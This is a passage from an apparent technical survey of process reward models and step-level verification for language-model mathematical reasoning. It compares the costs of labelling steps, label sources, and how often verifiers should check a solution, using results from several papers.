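The effective number of independent rollouts can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between rollouts, however many the developer adds. With a correlation of 0.2, ten rollouts count as 3.6 independent ones, and 500 count as about 5. A fivefold increase in data extends the critical horizon by 15 steps at η = 0.9 and by fewer than five at η = 0.7. A check in the middle of a 300-step solution shortens the longest stretch without feedback by 150 steps.

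Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 among a language model's rollouts on GSM8K's grade-school problems. Sixteen rollouts were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, slightly above the theoretical maximum of 2.0.

The cap doesn't apply when a fixed model draws rollouts independently from one partial solution. Their results are then independent given that partial solution, so 16 rollouts count as 16 samples for estimating its success rate. Results are correlated when a learner pools rollouts from many questions to find out something general, because rollouts on the same hard question tend to fail together. Signal decay affects even independent rollouts. If a step 100 steps from the end changes the success rate by a fraction of a percentage point, detecting the change takes hundreds of thousands of rollouts.

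Raising the sampling temperature makes a model's choices more random. This makes rollouts less alike, which lowers ρ, but it can also lower η, which makes the signal fade faster. Emadi therefore recommends a moderate temperature.

### Where to put the checks

If the signal fades at the same rate everywhere, even spacing is best. The hardest step to judge is the one at the start of the longest unchecked stretch. With m checks, that stretch is at least H/(m + 1) steps long, rounded up, and even spacing achieves this minimum.

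If the rate varies, a greedy rule uses the fewest checks. Each step uses up ln(1/η_t) of a budget of about ln(nΔ²), and the rule places each check as late as the budget allows. No valid schedule can place its first check later, and the same reasoning applies to each subsequent check, so no valid schedule can use fewer.

One of Emadi's examples is a 50-stage customer journey in which η is 0.6 for the first 11 stages and 0.95 afterwards. With 1,000 outcomes, the budget is 5.91. The first 11 stages use 5.62 of it, so the greedy rule puts a single check at stage 16, and the remaining stages fit within a second budget. A check at the midpoint, stage 25, would come too late because the first 25 stages use 6.34. If reasoning behaves the same way, checks belong where later steps most quickly obscure what came before, which need not be where errors are most common.

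Using the fewest checks per solution does not always minimize the total number of checks. Emadi suggests adding checks only until every step is within the critical horizon, on the grounds that further ones save few samples, but under the sample-size formula they can save many. The next table again uses η = 0.9, H = 300 and Δ² = 0.1, and shows how many solutions a learner needs to judge the hardest step and how many checks that takes in total.

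| Checks per solution | Longest stretch | Solutions | Total checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 376,000 | 753,000 |
| 5 | 50 | 1,940 | 9,700 |
| 9 | 30 | 236 | 2,100 |
| 29 | 10 | 29 | 840 |
| 59 | 5 | 17 | 1,000 |
| 299 | 1 | 12 | 3,600 |

Two checks per solution are enough if a million outcomes are available, but this takes about 900 times as many checks in total as 29 checks per solution. The total is lowest when the stretch between checks is about 1/ln(1/η) steps long, which is 9.5 here. Checking too often and checking too seldom both raise the total, but checking too seldom raises it far more, as with the time lost to rework in the previous section. Only the ratios carry over to training a verifier. The absolute numbers are too low for that because they are for a single yes-or-no question about one step.

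Longer solutions need more checks in any case. If the number of solutions is allowed to grow only polynomially with their length H, the number of checks per solution must grow at least as fast as H/log H, which is nearly proportional to H.

### What Emadi tested

Emadi tested the decay, horizon and placement results only on artificial chains with a known η. The measured decay matched the formula exactly, but this mainly confirms the algebra, because the chains were built to make the bound hold with equality.

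The horizon test is more informative. With 40 steps, η = 0.7 and 1,000 samples per hypothesis, the predicted horizon was 26 steps. A simple classifier identified the correct version of a step 89% of the time from one step away, and its accuracy fell to chance at about 23 steps. In the placement test, with 20 steps and three checks, the worst-case error was 0.41 for even spacing, 0.69 for random placement, and 0.77 for checks bunched near the beginning or end.

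Apart from the rollout correlation, the only test on a language model's reasoning concerned how to combine step rewards. A model that gets 99% of steps right completes only 37% of its 100-step solutions without a mistake. Adding up step rewards can therefore give a high score to a solution that is mostly right but fails. Rewarding only flawless solutions gives too weak a learning signal at first. At 95% accuracy per step, the signal for a 100-step solution is 0.6% of what the sum provides. Emadi proposes starting with the sum and gradually shifting to rewarding only flawless solutions.

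In eight of 50 GSM8K solutions, the automatic verifier rated at least 80% of the steps correct, but the final answer was wrong. In six of these, it rated every step correct. It checked only whether the calculations were consistent, so it missed errors in setting up the problem or reading off the answer. Those six solutions therefore show a limitation of the verifier more than a problem with adding up rewards.

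### Fewer examples but more labels

A method that needs fewer labelled solutions can still need more labels in total. Guo (2026), in the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, compares how many labelled solutions it takes to train a verifier to a given accuracy. According to Guo's theorem, outcome supervision needs more solutions than process supervision, by a factor that grows as H/ln H for H-step solutions (n/ln n in the thesis's notation). That is 6.7 times as many for 20-step solutions and 21.7 times as many for 100-step ones.

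The thesis describes the 6.7 as measured in one remark, but it is just 20/ln 20. The measured ratio was 4.8 ± 0.3, on MATH problems with an average of 14.3 steps. For that length the formula gives 5.4, or 4.1 after a correction for wrong labels. The agreement is good, but one ratio at one average length can't confirm the formula, because a factor of H/3 would fit just as well.

The theorem is less convincing evidence than the measurement. Guo gives an upper bound of d·H·ln(T/H)/T on the error after T examples with step labels, and a lower bound of d·H·ln(T)/T with outcome labels, where d measures how complex the class of generators is. Both bounds contain the factor H, and for 20 steps and a million examples they differ by a factor of only 1.3, so they don't establish a ratio of 6.7. Guo also concedes that d may be around a billion for current models, which makes the bounds meaningless for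 realistic amounts of data.

The larger issue for cost is that a 20-step example needs 20 step labels but only one outcome label. The H/ln H advantage in examples then becomes a disadvantage of ln H in labels:

| Steps per solution | Outcome-labelled solutions per step-labelled one | Step labels used per outcome label |
|---|---|---|
| 14.3 (measured) | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| 20 (formula) | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 100 (formula) | 21.7 | 4.6 |

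Which method costs less depends on the cost of producing a solution. If checking the answer is free, the formula implies that step labels are cheaper for 20-step solutions only when one label costs less than about 28% as much as producing a solution. Human labels cost far more than that for short mathematics problems, where a model can write another solution for a fraction of a cent, but they may fall well below the limit for an agent that needs hours for each attempt. Labelling only up to the first mistake, as Lightman and colleagues did, also reduces the number of labels per wrong solution.

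Guo adds a condition, "chain non-redundancy", meaning that different generators can produce the same distribution of answers by different reasoning. Without it, the theorem gives step labels no advantage beyond a constant factor. To test the condition, Guo suggests training two models from different random starting points and, if their final accuracy matches, comparing their intermediate steps.

### How these results fit together

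Emadi attributes the conflict with Jia and colleagues to coverage, which grows exponentially with length in deep processes. This explanation works if a state is the full text, but less well for Emadi's own coarse states. In the three-state example, every state has at least a 10% chance of coming next, so a new policy can visit a state at most ten times as often as it appears in the data, however long the process is.

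The remaining difference is what the learner has to achieve. Jia and colleagues ask for a policy that gets nearly the best expected result, which can ignore a step with a negligible effect. Emadi asks whether that step was right, however little it affects the result. Outcomes can therefore be enough for learning to produce good answers even when they are useless for finding out whether an early step was sound.

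The problem behind the 2^H lower bound violates a different assumption, because success that depends on every step is not a sum of step rewards. Recording in the state whether all steps so far were right, and rewarding only the last step, turns success into such a sum, but then the coverage assumption fails instead. In the lock, a random guesser reaches the state where all 20 dials are right only about once in a million attempts.

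Guo's ratio is easier to reconcile with the theorem of Jia and colleagues. The ratio concerns training a verifier instead of a policy, and a factor of H/ln H is smaller than the power of H that the theorem allows, since a problem that is "no harder up to polynomial factors" can still require several times as much data.

### Verifiers that the generator can consult

These theorems concern learning, but a verifier can also help while the model writes. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts how often an algorithm has to call the generator when it has such a verifier. The paper's ideal verifier determines whether a partial text can be continued into a valid one.

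Their simplest example resembles the typing monkey in the previous section. The generator writes D random bits, and the only valid text is all zeros. Writing complete texts until one passes takes D·2^D generator calls on average, while checking after every bit takes 2D. For 20 bits, that is 40 generator calls instead of about 21 million, and 40 verifier calls instead of about a million. Frequent checking thus adds verifier calls to each attempt but can reduce the total number.

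Botta and colleagues also construct a task that any algorithm needs at least 2^(D−1) expected calls to solve without such a verifier. The generator contains a secret string of D − 1 bits and returns no useful information until the algorithm queries exactly that string. With the verifier, an algorithm can solve any task of this kind by trying every possible next token at each position, and the number of calls is at most D times the vocabulary size.

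However, building the ideal verifier may be as hard as finding the solution. Botta and colleagues use the knapsack problem, which involves choosing numbers that add up to a given total, to show that generation can be NP-hard even when checking a finished text is easy. Their verifier would make that problem easy, so no efficient algorithm can do the verifier's job unless P = NP. In such cases, the verifier does the hard computation instead of the generator.

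A search can also drop weak attempts early without any step verifier. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses beam search that ranks partial solutions by their probability under the generator and uses a reward model only on finished ones. If the generator picks the right token with probability 0.8 at each of 50 positions, it writes the whole right answer about once in 70,000 attempts. Best-of-N depends on this small probability, whereas the main search term for beam search depends on the probability at a single position and grows only polynomially with length.

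However, He and colleagues assume that the beginning of the right answer is always clearly more likely than any other beginning of the same length. Under that assumption, always taking the most likely token gives the right answer, and the algorithm needs to search only because it has to estimate the probabilities from samples. The theorem therefore doesn't apply when the model is confidently wrong, which is when an independent check would be most useful.

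Real verifiers make mistakes, and *Verify to Amplify* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. Accepting a faulty step can lead to a wrong answer, while rejecting a correct one can make the system give up and return "I don't know". More checks give a verifier more chances to catch errors, but also to reject correct steps. If it wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps, independently, it will reject at least one step in 63% of flawless 100-step solutions.

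Letting the generator go back several steps reduces the damage from verifier errors. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that, under one model of these errors, a suitable form of backtracking limits how far mistakes build up over a long text. Botta and colleagues tested a simpler version, which erases a few tokens when the verifier rejects the text and stops using the verifier after a fixed number of rejections.

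On a bracket-matching task, they trained a single-layer verifier on 792 examples and used it with a small model on prompts where that model had made mistakes. Allowing up to four corrections of six tokens each raised the model's accuracy from 33% to 92%. On 10,000 new prompts of an unusual kind, allowing up to four corrections of four tokens each reduced errors from 240 to 179.

The gain was smaller on a more realistic task, in which a 7-billion-parameter model wrote test cases for a Python function. The share of requested test cases that were correct and distinct rose from 66.0% to 71.4%, a difference not much larger than its standard error. With a verifier that gave random scores, the share was 66.3%. The trained verifier worked better when it flagged only errors it rated as very likely, because only four corrections were allowed in a text of up to 384 tokens.

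## Experiments on making step labels cheaper

Under Guo's formula in the previous section, a step label is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 28% as much as producing a 20-step solution. Human labels on short mathematics problems cost far more than that, so most experiments since 2023 have used a model to label steps, labelled fewer solutions, or worked out step scores from final answers alone.

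### Labels from rollouts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced human step labels with labels computed from rollouts. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A separate model, the completer, wrote eight rollouts from each partial solution. The soft label for the step is the share of rollouts that reach the correct answer, and the hard label is 1 if any do and 0 if none do. If two of the eight succeed, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1. The team trained with hard labels because these needed no changes to ordinary language-model training.

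The rollouts take far more computation than the solution itself. For a ten-step solution, the completer writes nine more steps from the first partial solution, eight from the second, and so on down to one from the ninth, which makes 45. Eight rollouts from each bring the total to 360 steps, as many as in 36 complete solutions. With K rollouts from each partial solution and T steps, the cost is:

$$K\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}\ \text{steps} \;=\; K\,\frac{T-1}{2}\ \text{solutions}$$

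Labeling the steps of a 20-step solution therefore takes rollouts equivalent to 76 full solutions. Each label takes about four times as much computation as a solution, or 14 times Guo's limit. By that formula, a developer with free answer checks and plenty of problems would do better to generate more solutions and label only their answers.

The step labels produced better verifiers than outcome labels did from the same set of solutions. Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions and had each verifier choose among 256 candidates per problem. On MATH, with a 70-billion-parameter generator, the PRM chose a correct solution 44.5% of the time, the ORM 40.4% and majority voting 39.4%. With a stronger generator, the figures were 47.0%, 45.3% and 45.4%. In reinforcement learning, the PRM raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, and the ORM raised it to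 31.3%. However, the PRM required more computation, because its labels needed rollouts and the ORM's did not.

### Searching for the first error

If a PRM only needs labels up to the first mistake, as Lightman and colleagues assumed, not every partial solution has to be tested. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces OmegaPRM, a method that uses binary search to find the mistake. The completer generates rollouts from the middle of a wrong solution. If at least one succeeds, the first half counts as correct and the search moves to the second half. If all fail, the mistake is probably in the first half. In one example, the success rates after steps 4, 6 and 7 are 0.25, 0.5 and 0, so step 7 is the first error.

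For a ten-step solution, this takes three or four tests instead of nine. If the first error is equally likely at every step, the rollouts total 134 steps on average instead of 360, or about 13 solutions' worth instead of 36. Early errors take the most rollout steps to find, up to 232, because rollouts from early partial solutions are longer. Testing the steps in order and stopping at the first failure would average 264 rollout steps, so more than half of the saving comes from the search itself. The saving is larger for longer solutions, since a 100-step solution needs about seven tests instead of 99.

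Luo and colleagues also stored every rollout in a tree and ran further searches from points in it. They gave priority to wrong answers that branched off from partial solutions with high success rates, because the generator should have been able to avoid those mistakes. Such a tree can also supply labels for groups of steps if neighbouring steps are merged. The method produced over 1.5 million step labels without human labelling. Together with score-weighted majority voting, the resulting PRM raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini Pro on 500 MATH problems from 51% to 69.4%, though voting alone would probably have produced part of that gain.

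Binary search depends heavily on each test being right, and the calculated saving assumes that every test is. If a problem is so hard that only 10% of rollouts from a correct partial solution succeed, all eight rollouts in a test will fail 43% of the time. The search then continues in the wrong half.

### What a rollout label measures

A rollout label estimates the chance of later success, not whether the step is correct. A correct step can therefore get a low label if the completer can't finish the problem, and a wrong step can get a high one if the completer repairs the mistake or reaches the right answer by luck. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), a PRM trained on rollout labels gave a low score to a correct conversion of 212 in base 3 to 23, and a high score to the claim that 481 is prime (it is 13 × 37). *SCAN* (2025) attributes such misjudgements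 mainly to the limits of the completer.

Extra rollouts make hard labels more reliable for correct steps but less reliable for wrong ones. If the completer recovers from a wrong step in 10% of rollouts, the hard label marks that step as good 57% of the time with eight rollouts and 97% of the time with 32.

Soft labels avoid that problem. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) describes a PRM trained on the success rate itself, so that a rate near 0.5 has less influence than one near 0 or 1. But if the completer never solves a problem, even a correct step in it gets a high-confidence label of 0.

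The losses are largest on hard problems. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares two PRMs built on the same 7-billion-parameter model, using ProcessBench, the error-finding test from the section on compute. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of how often the verifier finds the first wrong step in a faulty solution and how often it accepts a sound one, so a verifier that accepts everything scores zero.

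| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| People (Lightman and colleagues' data) | 75,000 | 68.3 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The rollout-trained PRM was trained on over 11 times as many solutions, yet it comes close only on grade-school problems. Its main fault is that it accepts too much. *SPRM* (Bao, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, this PRM accepted 95.6% of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 4.0% of the faulty ones. That fits the behaviour of hard labels, which mark a step as good if at least one rollout succeeds.

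One remedy is to check the rollout labels against a second source. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a filter that keeps a solution only if the rollouts and a language model judge place the first error at the same step. The filter kept about 40% of 860,000 solutions. On ProcessBench, a PRM trained on these solutions did much better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter shortened training but did not reduce the amount of labelling, because every solution needed both kinds of label.

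The same three PRMs did about equally well at choosing among finished solutions. That task mostly requires judging which solution is likely to have the right answer, and rollout labels measure something close to that.

### Labelling only the uncertain solutions

A judge can also replace the rollouts, often with less computation. If each step has 100 tokens, a 7-billion-parameter completer needs about 500 trillion operations to generate the 360 rollout steps for a ten-step solution. A 32-billion-parameter judge needs about 130 trillion to read the solution and write 1,000 tokens about it.

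Choosing which solutions to label, known as active learning, reduces the cost further. Lightman and colleagues estimated that it makes labels 2.6 times as efficient, based on an experiment in which their large PRM supplied the labels. A small PRM, trained on one solution per problem, first scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions they selected for labelling, 80% were the highest-rated solutions with wrong answers, and 20% were the highest-rated of the rest. They then compared how quickly accuracy rose with the number of labelled solutions when solutions were selected this way and when they were chosen at random.

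The largest selected set, with 200 of the 1,000 solutions to each problem, did slightly worse than the trend predicted, probably because taking so many made the selection less strict. Retraining the small PRM as labels came in was unstable and brought no improvement. The factor of 2.6 also covers only labels. The generator still had to write 1,000 solutions per problem, which is worthwhile when people do the labelling but much less so when labels cost little.

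Duan and colleagues choose solutions by the verifier's uncertainty, so they don't need to know which answers are wrong. Their ActPRM, from April 2025, has one shared network and many small output layers, or heads, each of which gives its own probability that a step is correct. The heads start from different random values, so they tend to disagree about unfamiliar steps. For step i, let μᵢ be the average of their probabilities and σᵢ the standard deviation. A solution goes to the judge if, at any step up to the first one that ActPRM considers wrong (μᵢ below 0.5):

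$$\max(\mu_i,\,1-\mu_i) < 0.95 \quad\text{or}\quad \sigma_i > 0.005$$

The first condition catches steps where the heads' average confidence is low, and the second catches steps where their predictions vary. A step with an average of 0.97 and a deviation of 0.002 passes without a label. If the average drops to 0.8, or the deviation rises to 0.01, the whole solution goes to the judge. Using both conditions worked better than using either alone.

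In a test with 100,000 solutions, ActPRM reached an F1 of 67.3 on ProcessBench with half the labels, the same as when it was trained on all of them. Training on a randomly selected half scored 3.3 points lower. The saving may be slightly overstated, because the team tried 12 combinations of thresholds and chose one based on ProcessBench scores. Most of the other combinations also beat random selection.

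The team then applied the rule to 1,061,763 unlabelled solutions and kept 563,030, or 53%, although the paper's abstract gives 60%. After training on these, ActPRM scored 75.0 on ProcessBench, against 73.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a PRM of the same size trained on filtered labels like those described above. Both scored 65.5 on PRMBench, a test made by inserting errors into correct solutions. The judge that supplied ActPRM's labels scored higher than ActPRM on ProcessBench, at 81.6.

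Duan and colleagues estimate that producing their labels took 6% as many generated tokens as producing those for the Qwen model, which took over 17 billion. Selection explains only part of the reduction, since it removed 47% of the labels. Much of the rest probably comes from not using rollouts.

### Many judgements of the same step

*ScalePRM* (December 2025) instead uses more computation per label to avoid needing known answers. A 32-billion-parameter verifier checked each of about 64,000 solutions 16 times, and a majority vote decided the label of each step. A PRM trained on the results scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 when the verifier checked each solution only once.

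Checking once with a verifier that had been given the correct answer scored 66.4, slightly worse than the vote. Access to the answer apparently biased the verifier, which approved flawed steps in solutions that reached the correct answer and rejected sound steps in those that didn't. On 788 hand-labelled steps, the vote agreed with the human labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check.

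Under the same assumptions as before, 16 checks of 1,000 tokens each would take about 1,100 trillion operations, roughly twice as many as the rollouts. The method therefore reduces human work and the need for answer keys, but it uses more computation. It is most useful for problems without known answers.

A better score at finding errors did not guarantee a better reward for reinforcement learning. The PRM that scored 67.5 on ProcessBench raised a generator's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks to 44.1%, about the same as the 43.9% from rewarding correct answers alone. A version that explained each verdict scored 65.7 on ProcessBench but raised the generator's accuracy to 47.4%.

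### Step scores from outcomes alone

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train an ORM on final answers and obtain step scores from it without any step labels. This works because their ORM compares two language models instead of outputting a score directly. Training changes one model, π_θ, and leaves the other, the reference model π_ref, as it was. The score of a solution y is:

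$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The constant β sets the scale and was 0.05 in the experiments. Training raises r for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the others. Since the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its steps, the logarithm turns the score into a sum, with one term for each step:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

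These terms are the step rewards, and the two models together form an implicit PRM. If training halves a step's probability, the step's reward is 0.05 × ln 0.5, or about −0.035.

The running total of these rewards, q_t, is also related to how the solution is likely to end. To see this, split the solution into the part written so far, y_≤t, and the rest, z:

$$e^{r(y)/\beta} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid y_{\le t})}$$

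Now average over all the endings z that the reference model might write. Each ending has weight π_ref(z | y_≤t), which cancels the denominator of the second fraction. What remains is the sum of π_θ(z | y_≤t) over all endings, and that is 1. The first fraction equals e^(q_t/β), so:

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right]$$

The running total is therefore a kind of average of the scores the ORM would give if the reference model finished the solution, with high scores counting for more. It always lies between the plain average, which corresponds to a soft label, and the maximum, which corresponds to a hard label. The implicit PRM computes it in a single pass, without the sampling that rollouts use to estimate such averages.

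This equation holds for any two models, however badly trained, so it can't show that the step rewards are right. Every mistake in the ORM's score carries over to the step rewards. Errors at different steps can also cancel in the total, the same difficulty that Jia and colleagues faced in their proof.

Yuan and colleagues compared this method with their own version of rollout labelling on the same 33,000 problems, with eight solutions per problem. The rollout method needed 38.8 times as many FLOPs for data collection and training as an implicit PRM trained on individual solutions. The formula for ten-step solutions gives a similar ratio, 37, if it counts the compute for writing the original solution. The next table shows how often each verifier chose a correct solution on MATH, averaged over three generators and over sets of 4, 16 and 64 solutions.

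| Verifier | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None (a single answer) | 39.1% |
| The reference model, without reward training | 45.8% |
| PRM trained on rollout labels | 47.8% |
| Implicit PRM trained on individual solutions | 48.4% |
| Implicit PRM trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions | 50.4% |

Ranking solutions by the reference model's own probabilities reached 45.8%, so more than half of the improvement over a single answer required no reward training. The factor of 38.8 applies to the version trained on individual solutions. That version did not beat majority voting by itself, but combining it with voting gave the best result of all.

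Further training on step labels from rollouts did not help either. The average for the version trained on pairs fell from 50.4% to 50.1%. The team warns that noisy labels or a poor training method could explain this, so the result doesn't prove that step labels are useless in general.

Implicit PRMs have so far been much worse at finding errors. Duan and colleagues list a ProcessBench score of 31.3 for EurusPRM-Stage2, a released implicit PRM. That is about the same as the score of the PRM that Wang and colleagues released (31.5) and far below that of the PRM trained on human labels (56.5).

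### The price of a second model

An implicit PRM saves computation in training but needs two models to score a solution. Yuan and colleagues measured the processor time for best-of-N with 8-billion-parameter verifiers. Here the time for writing the solutions is 100:

| Generator | Scoring, ordinary PRM | Scoring, implicit PRM | Total, ordinary PRM | Total, implicit PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 100.9 | 201.6 | 200.9 | 301.6 |
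| Llama, 8 billion | 71.1 | 141.7 | 171.1 | 241.7 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 11.1 | 22.2 | 111.1 | 122.2 |

The scoring times for the ordinary PRM are calculated from the totals, because the paper's own entries (33.5, 29.4 and 9.1) don't add up to them. The second model adds 50% to the total time with the smallest generator but only 10% with the largest. This extra time recurs with every question, unlike the saving in training.

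The reference model may be avoidable. When the team left it out of both training and use, average accuracy was 50.3%, almost the same as with it. They expect this to work only if the verifier starts from a strong model that has already learned from human preferences, as theirs had.

PRIME, a method by Cui and colleagues (2025), uses the implicit PRM in reinforcement learning. An answer checker already scores the generator's attempts, and PRIME uses the same scores to update the PRM during training. The PRM therefore needs no separate labelling and can adapt as the generator changes. *ScalePRM* reports an average accuracy of 43.6% for PRIME on the six benchmarks mentioned above, compared with 43.9% for rewarding correct answers alone. The two runs had different set-ups, so this comparison does not settle whether the step rewards helped, but it gives no sign of a large gain.

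### Dividing one outcome among the steps

Bao and colleagues also start from final answers but produce explicit step labels. They train a small network to predict whether a solution is correct from a language model's internal representation of each step. To label the steps, they gradually change a blank input into the real solution and add up how much each step contributes to the change in the network's prediction. The contributions of the question and all the steps sum to the total change. They label steps with positive contributions "good".

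These labels alone gave an F1 of 50.2 on ProcessBench. Discarding labels that conflicted with a second test, which blanks out a step and measures the effect on the prediction, raised the F1 to 55.4. Adding a score based on how often similar steps in other solutions led to success raised it to 60.0.

The team also tried labelling each step by the change in predicted success from before the step to after it, much like the advantages in the theory section. That gave only 35.5. When the true change is small, slight errors in the two predictions can reverse its sign.

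For a ten-step solution and a 4-billion-parameter model, Bao and colleagues estimate that their method takes 12.3 trillion operations and rollouts take 393 trillion. The difference is 32-fold because they assume 32 full-length rollouts per solution. The original scheme, with eight rollouts from each of nine partial solutions, would take about 160 trillion operations if the rollouts reuse cached text and 885 trillion if each one processes everything again. Their method would then reduce computation 13-fold or 72-fold. Their estimate also leaves out the computation needed to train the small network.

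The same paper has a useful comparison of label sources, all with the same 4-billion-parameter model and 20,000 solutions:

| Source of step labels | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|
| Final result copied to every step | 29.5 |
| Rollouts | 34.9 |
| People | 47.9 |
| Language model as judge | 57.0 |
| SPRM | 58.5 |

The human labels were for a different set of solutions, so their lower score doesn't mean people judge worse than models. The other four rows share one set of solutions. SPRM's lead over the judge is small, but both are more than 20 points ahead of rollouts.

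The quality of cheap labels matters even more when they are used to train a model that gives rewards. Bao and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with three runs for each kind of reward. Its accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 55.0% to 65.2% with rewards for correct answers alone, and to 70.0% with SPRM's step rewards added. With step rewards from a PRM trained on copied final results, accuracy reached only 58.2%, seven points lower than with no step rewards.

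## Experiments on checking less often

Labels that take less effort to produce make a verifier easier to build, but they don't reduce the number of times it runs. Chen and colleagues, whose compute formula appears earlier, tested whether a search needs a check after every step. They first measured how much scores change between checks. With an 8-billion-parameter PRM, over half of the changes across two steps were smaller than 1% of the score range, so many checks added almost no information. This doesn't show which checks are safe to skip, though, because one sharp drop after an error can matter more than ten checks that leave the score unchanged.

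### Variable Granularity Search

Their compute formula describes their algorithm, Variable Granularity Search. If the search keeps 16 partial solutions, the verifier scores 64 candidates and the search selects the best 16. The generator then extends each by g − 1 unchecked steps and generates four versions of the next step.

When g = 1, this method is beam search. When g = L, the length of a full solution, the verifier scores only finished solutions, as in best-of-N. With four alternatives, the method is only roughly equivalent to best-of-N, because by the compute formula the 64 finished candidates would be 16 solutions with four different last steps each, while best-of-64 generates 64 independent solutions. The experiments used intervals of one to four steps and ran best-of-N separately.

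The generator could instead write g steps for each alternative before the next check. Chen and colleagues rejected this because earlier work had found that looking several steps ahead before scoring did not give the best results. Their design uses less computation, but an error in the unchecked steps carries over into all four alternatives that follow. The search can then recover only by dropping that solution for another.

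### Strong and weak generators

Chen and colleagues paired three generators with PRMs and tested them on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and on 90 harder AIME competition problems from three years. The search drew 4 to 256 samples per problem and chose the final answer by majority vote.

| Generator | Verifier size | Interval with the highest accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained for mathematics | 1.5 billion | 3 |
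| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained for mathematics | 7 billion | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, a general model | 1.5 billion | 1 |

This pattern fits the rework calculation in the section on compute, where a generator that makes fewer errors can go longer between checks. Checking every step was usually safer when compute was scarce, and longer intervals became more competitive as the compute budget grew.

Chen and colleagues report that checking every third step (g = 3) beat checking every step (g = 1) by about 4 points on MATH-500 with the strongest generator. Their other results suggest a smaller lead. Beam search, which checks every step, reached 89.3% at best. Choosing the best interval for each difficulty level on the test problems themselves gave 90.8%, and no single interval should beat that. The lead should therefore be at most about 1.5 points between the two peaks, or about 3 points at the budget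 where beam search did worst.

The saving in compute is more convincing. The search reached about 88% at g = 3 with a quarter of the compute it used to reach about 87.5% at g = 1.

### Choosing the interval by difficulty

Since the best interval varied, Chen and colleagues also chose it separately for each difficulty level and number of samples. They used one rule to save compute, choosing the longest interval that was at least as accurate as g = 1, and another to maximize accuracy, choosing the most accurate interval. They selected the intervals using 250 other MATH problems and tested them on MATH-500.

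The table compares the rules with beam search, best-of-N and diverse verifier tree search (DVTS), which splits the budget among separate beam searches to keep the solutions varied. The percentages in brackets show compute relative to beam search, and best-of-N and DVTS use about the same amount.

| Samples | Beam search | Best-of-N | DVTS | Compute-saving rule | Accuracy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
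| 64 | 87.0% | 87.6% | 89.2% | 88.6% (46%) | 90.1% (51%) |
| 128 | 89.3% | 87.4% | 89.7% | 89.9% (46%) | 90.1% (51%) |
| 256 | 88.8% | 87.2% | 89.5% | 90.4% (59%) | 90.4% (59%) |

The paper's main reported gains are 3.1 points over beam search and 3.6 over best-of-N, but the 3.6 comes from intervals chosen on the test problems. With intervals chosen in advance, the largest gain over best-of-N is 3.2 points. The accuracy rule beats DVTS by less than a point at every budget, or fewer than five problems out of 500. The main benefit is therefore similar accuracy for about half the compute.

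Both rules require knowing how hard a problem is before the search starts. The MATH dataset labels its problems by difficulty, but users' questions have no such labels.

### Where the saving comes from

Chen and colleagues point out that most of the saved compute comes from pruning candidates, not from calling the verifier less often. The generator extends only 16 of the 64 candidates, so it writes far less. They estimate that removing every check from beam search would save only about half a percent of the compute.

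That split depends on their low estimate of the verifier's compute. In the worked example from the section on compute, checking less often accounts for 18% of the total saving at g = 3 if the verifier reads each new token once, and 63% if it rereads everything.

A search can also write fewer alternatives without checking less often. With two alternatives and g = 1, the generator writes as much as it does with four alternatives and g = 3. In Chen and colleagues' comparison at equal compute, the setting with two alternatives tended to do better than the others at low and medium budgets, while all the settings performed about equally well at very high budgets. Part of the benefit they attribute to checking less often therefore probably comes from writing fewer alternatives.

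Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) test the interval between checks more cleanly in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In their search, every alternative runs for a whole block, so the generator writes about the same amount of text regardless of block length. Their verifier estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer. They varied the block length from 16 to 16,384 tokens on the 2024 AIME problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model.

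Blocks of 4,096 tokens gave the highest accuracy at all three budgets, and accuracy fell with shorter blocks. Solutions averaged 11,219 tokens, so at this length the verifier checked each one only two or three times. Choosing blocks at random with the same final vote gave lower accuracy, which shows that these few checks helped. Averaged over four competitions, the search reached 45.7% with a budget of 256 samples, compared with 43.2% when the verifier only weighted the votes of finished solutions. The best block length is a rough estimate because the interval test used just 30 problems.

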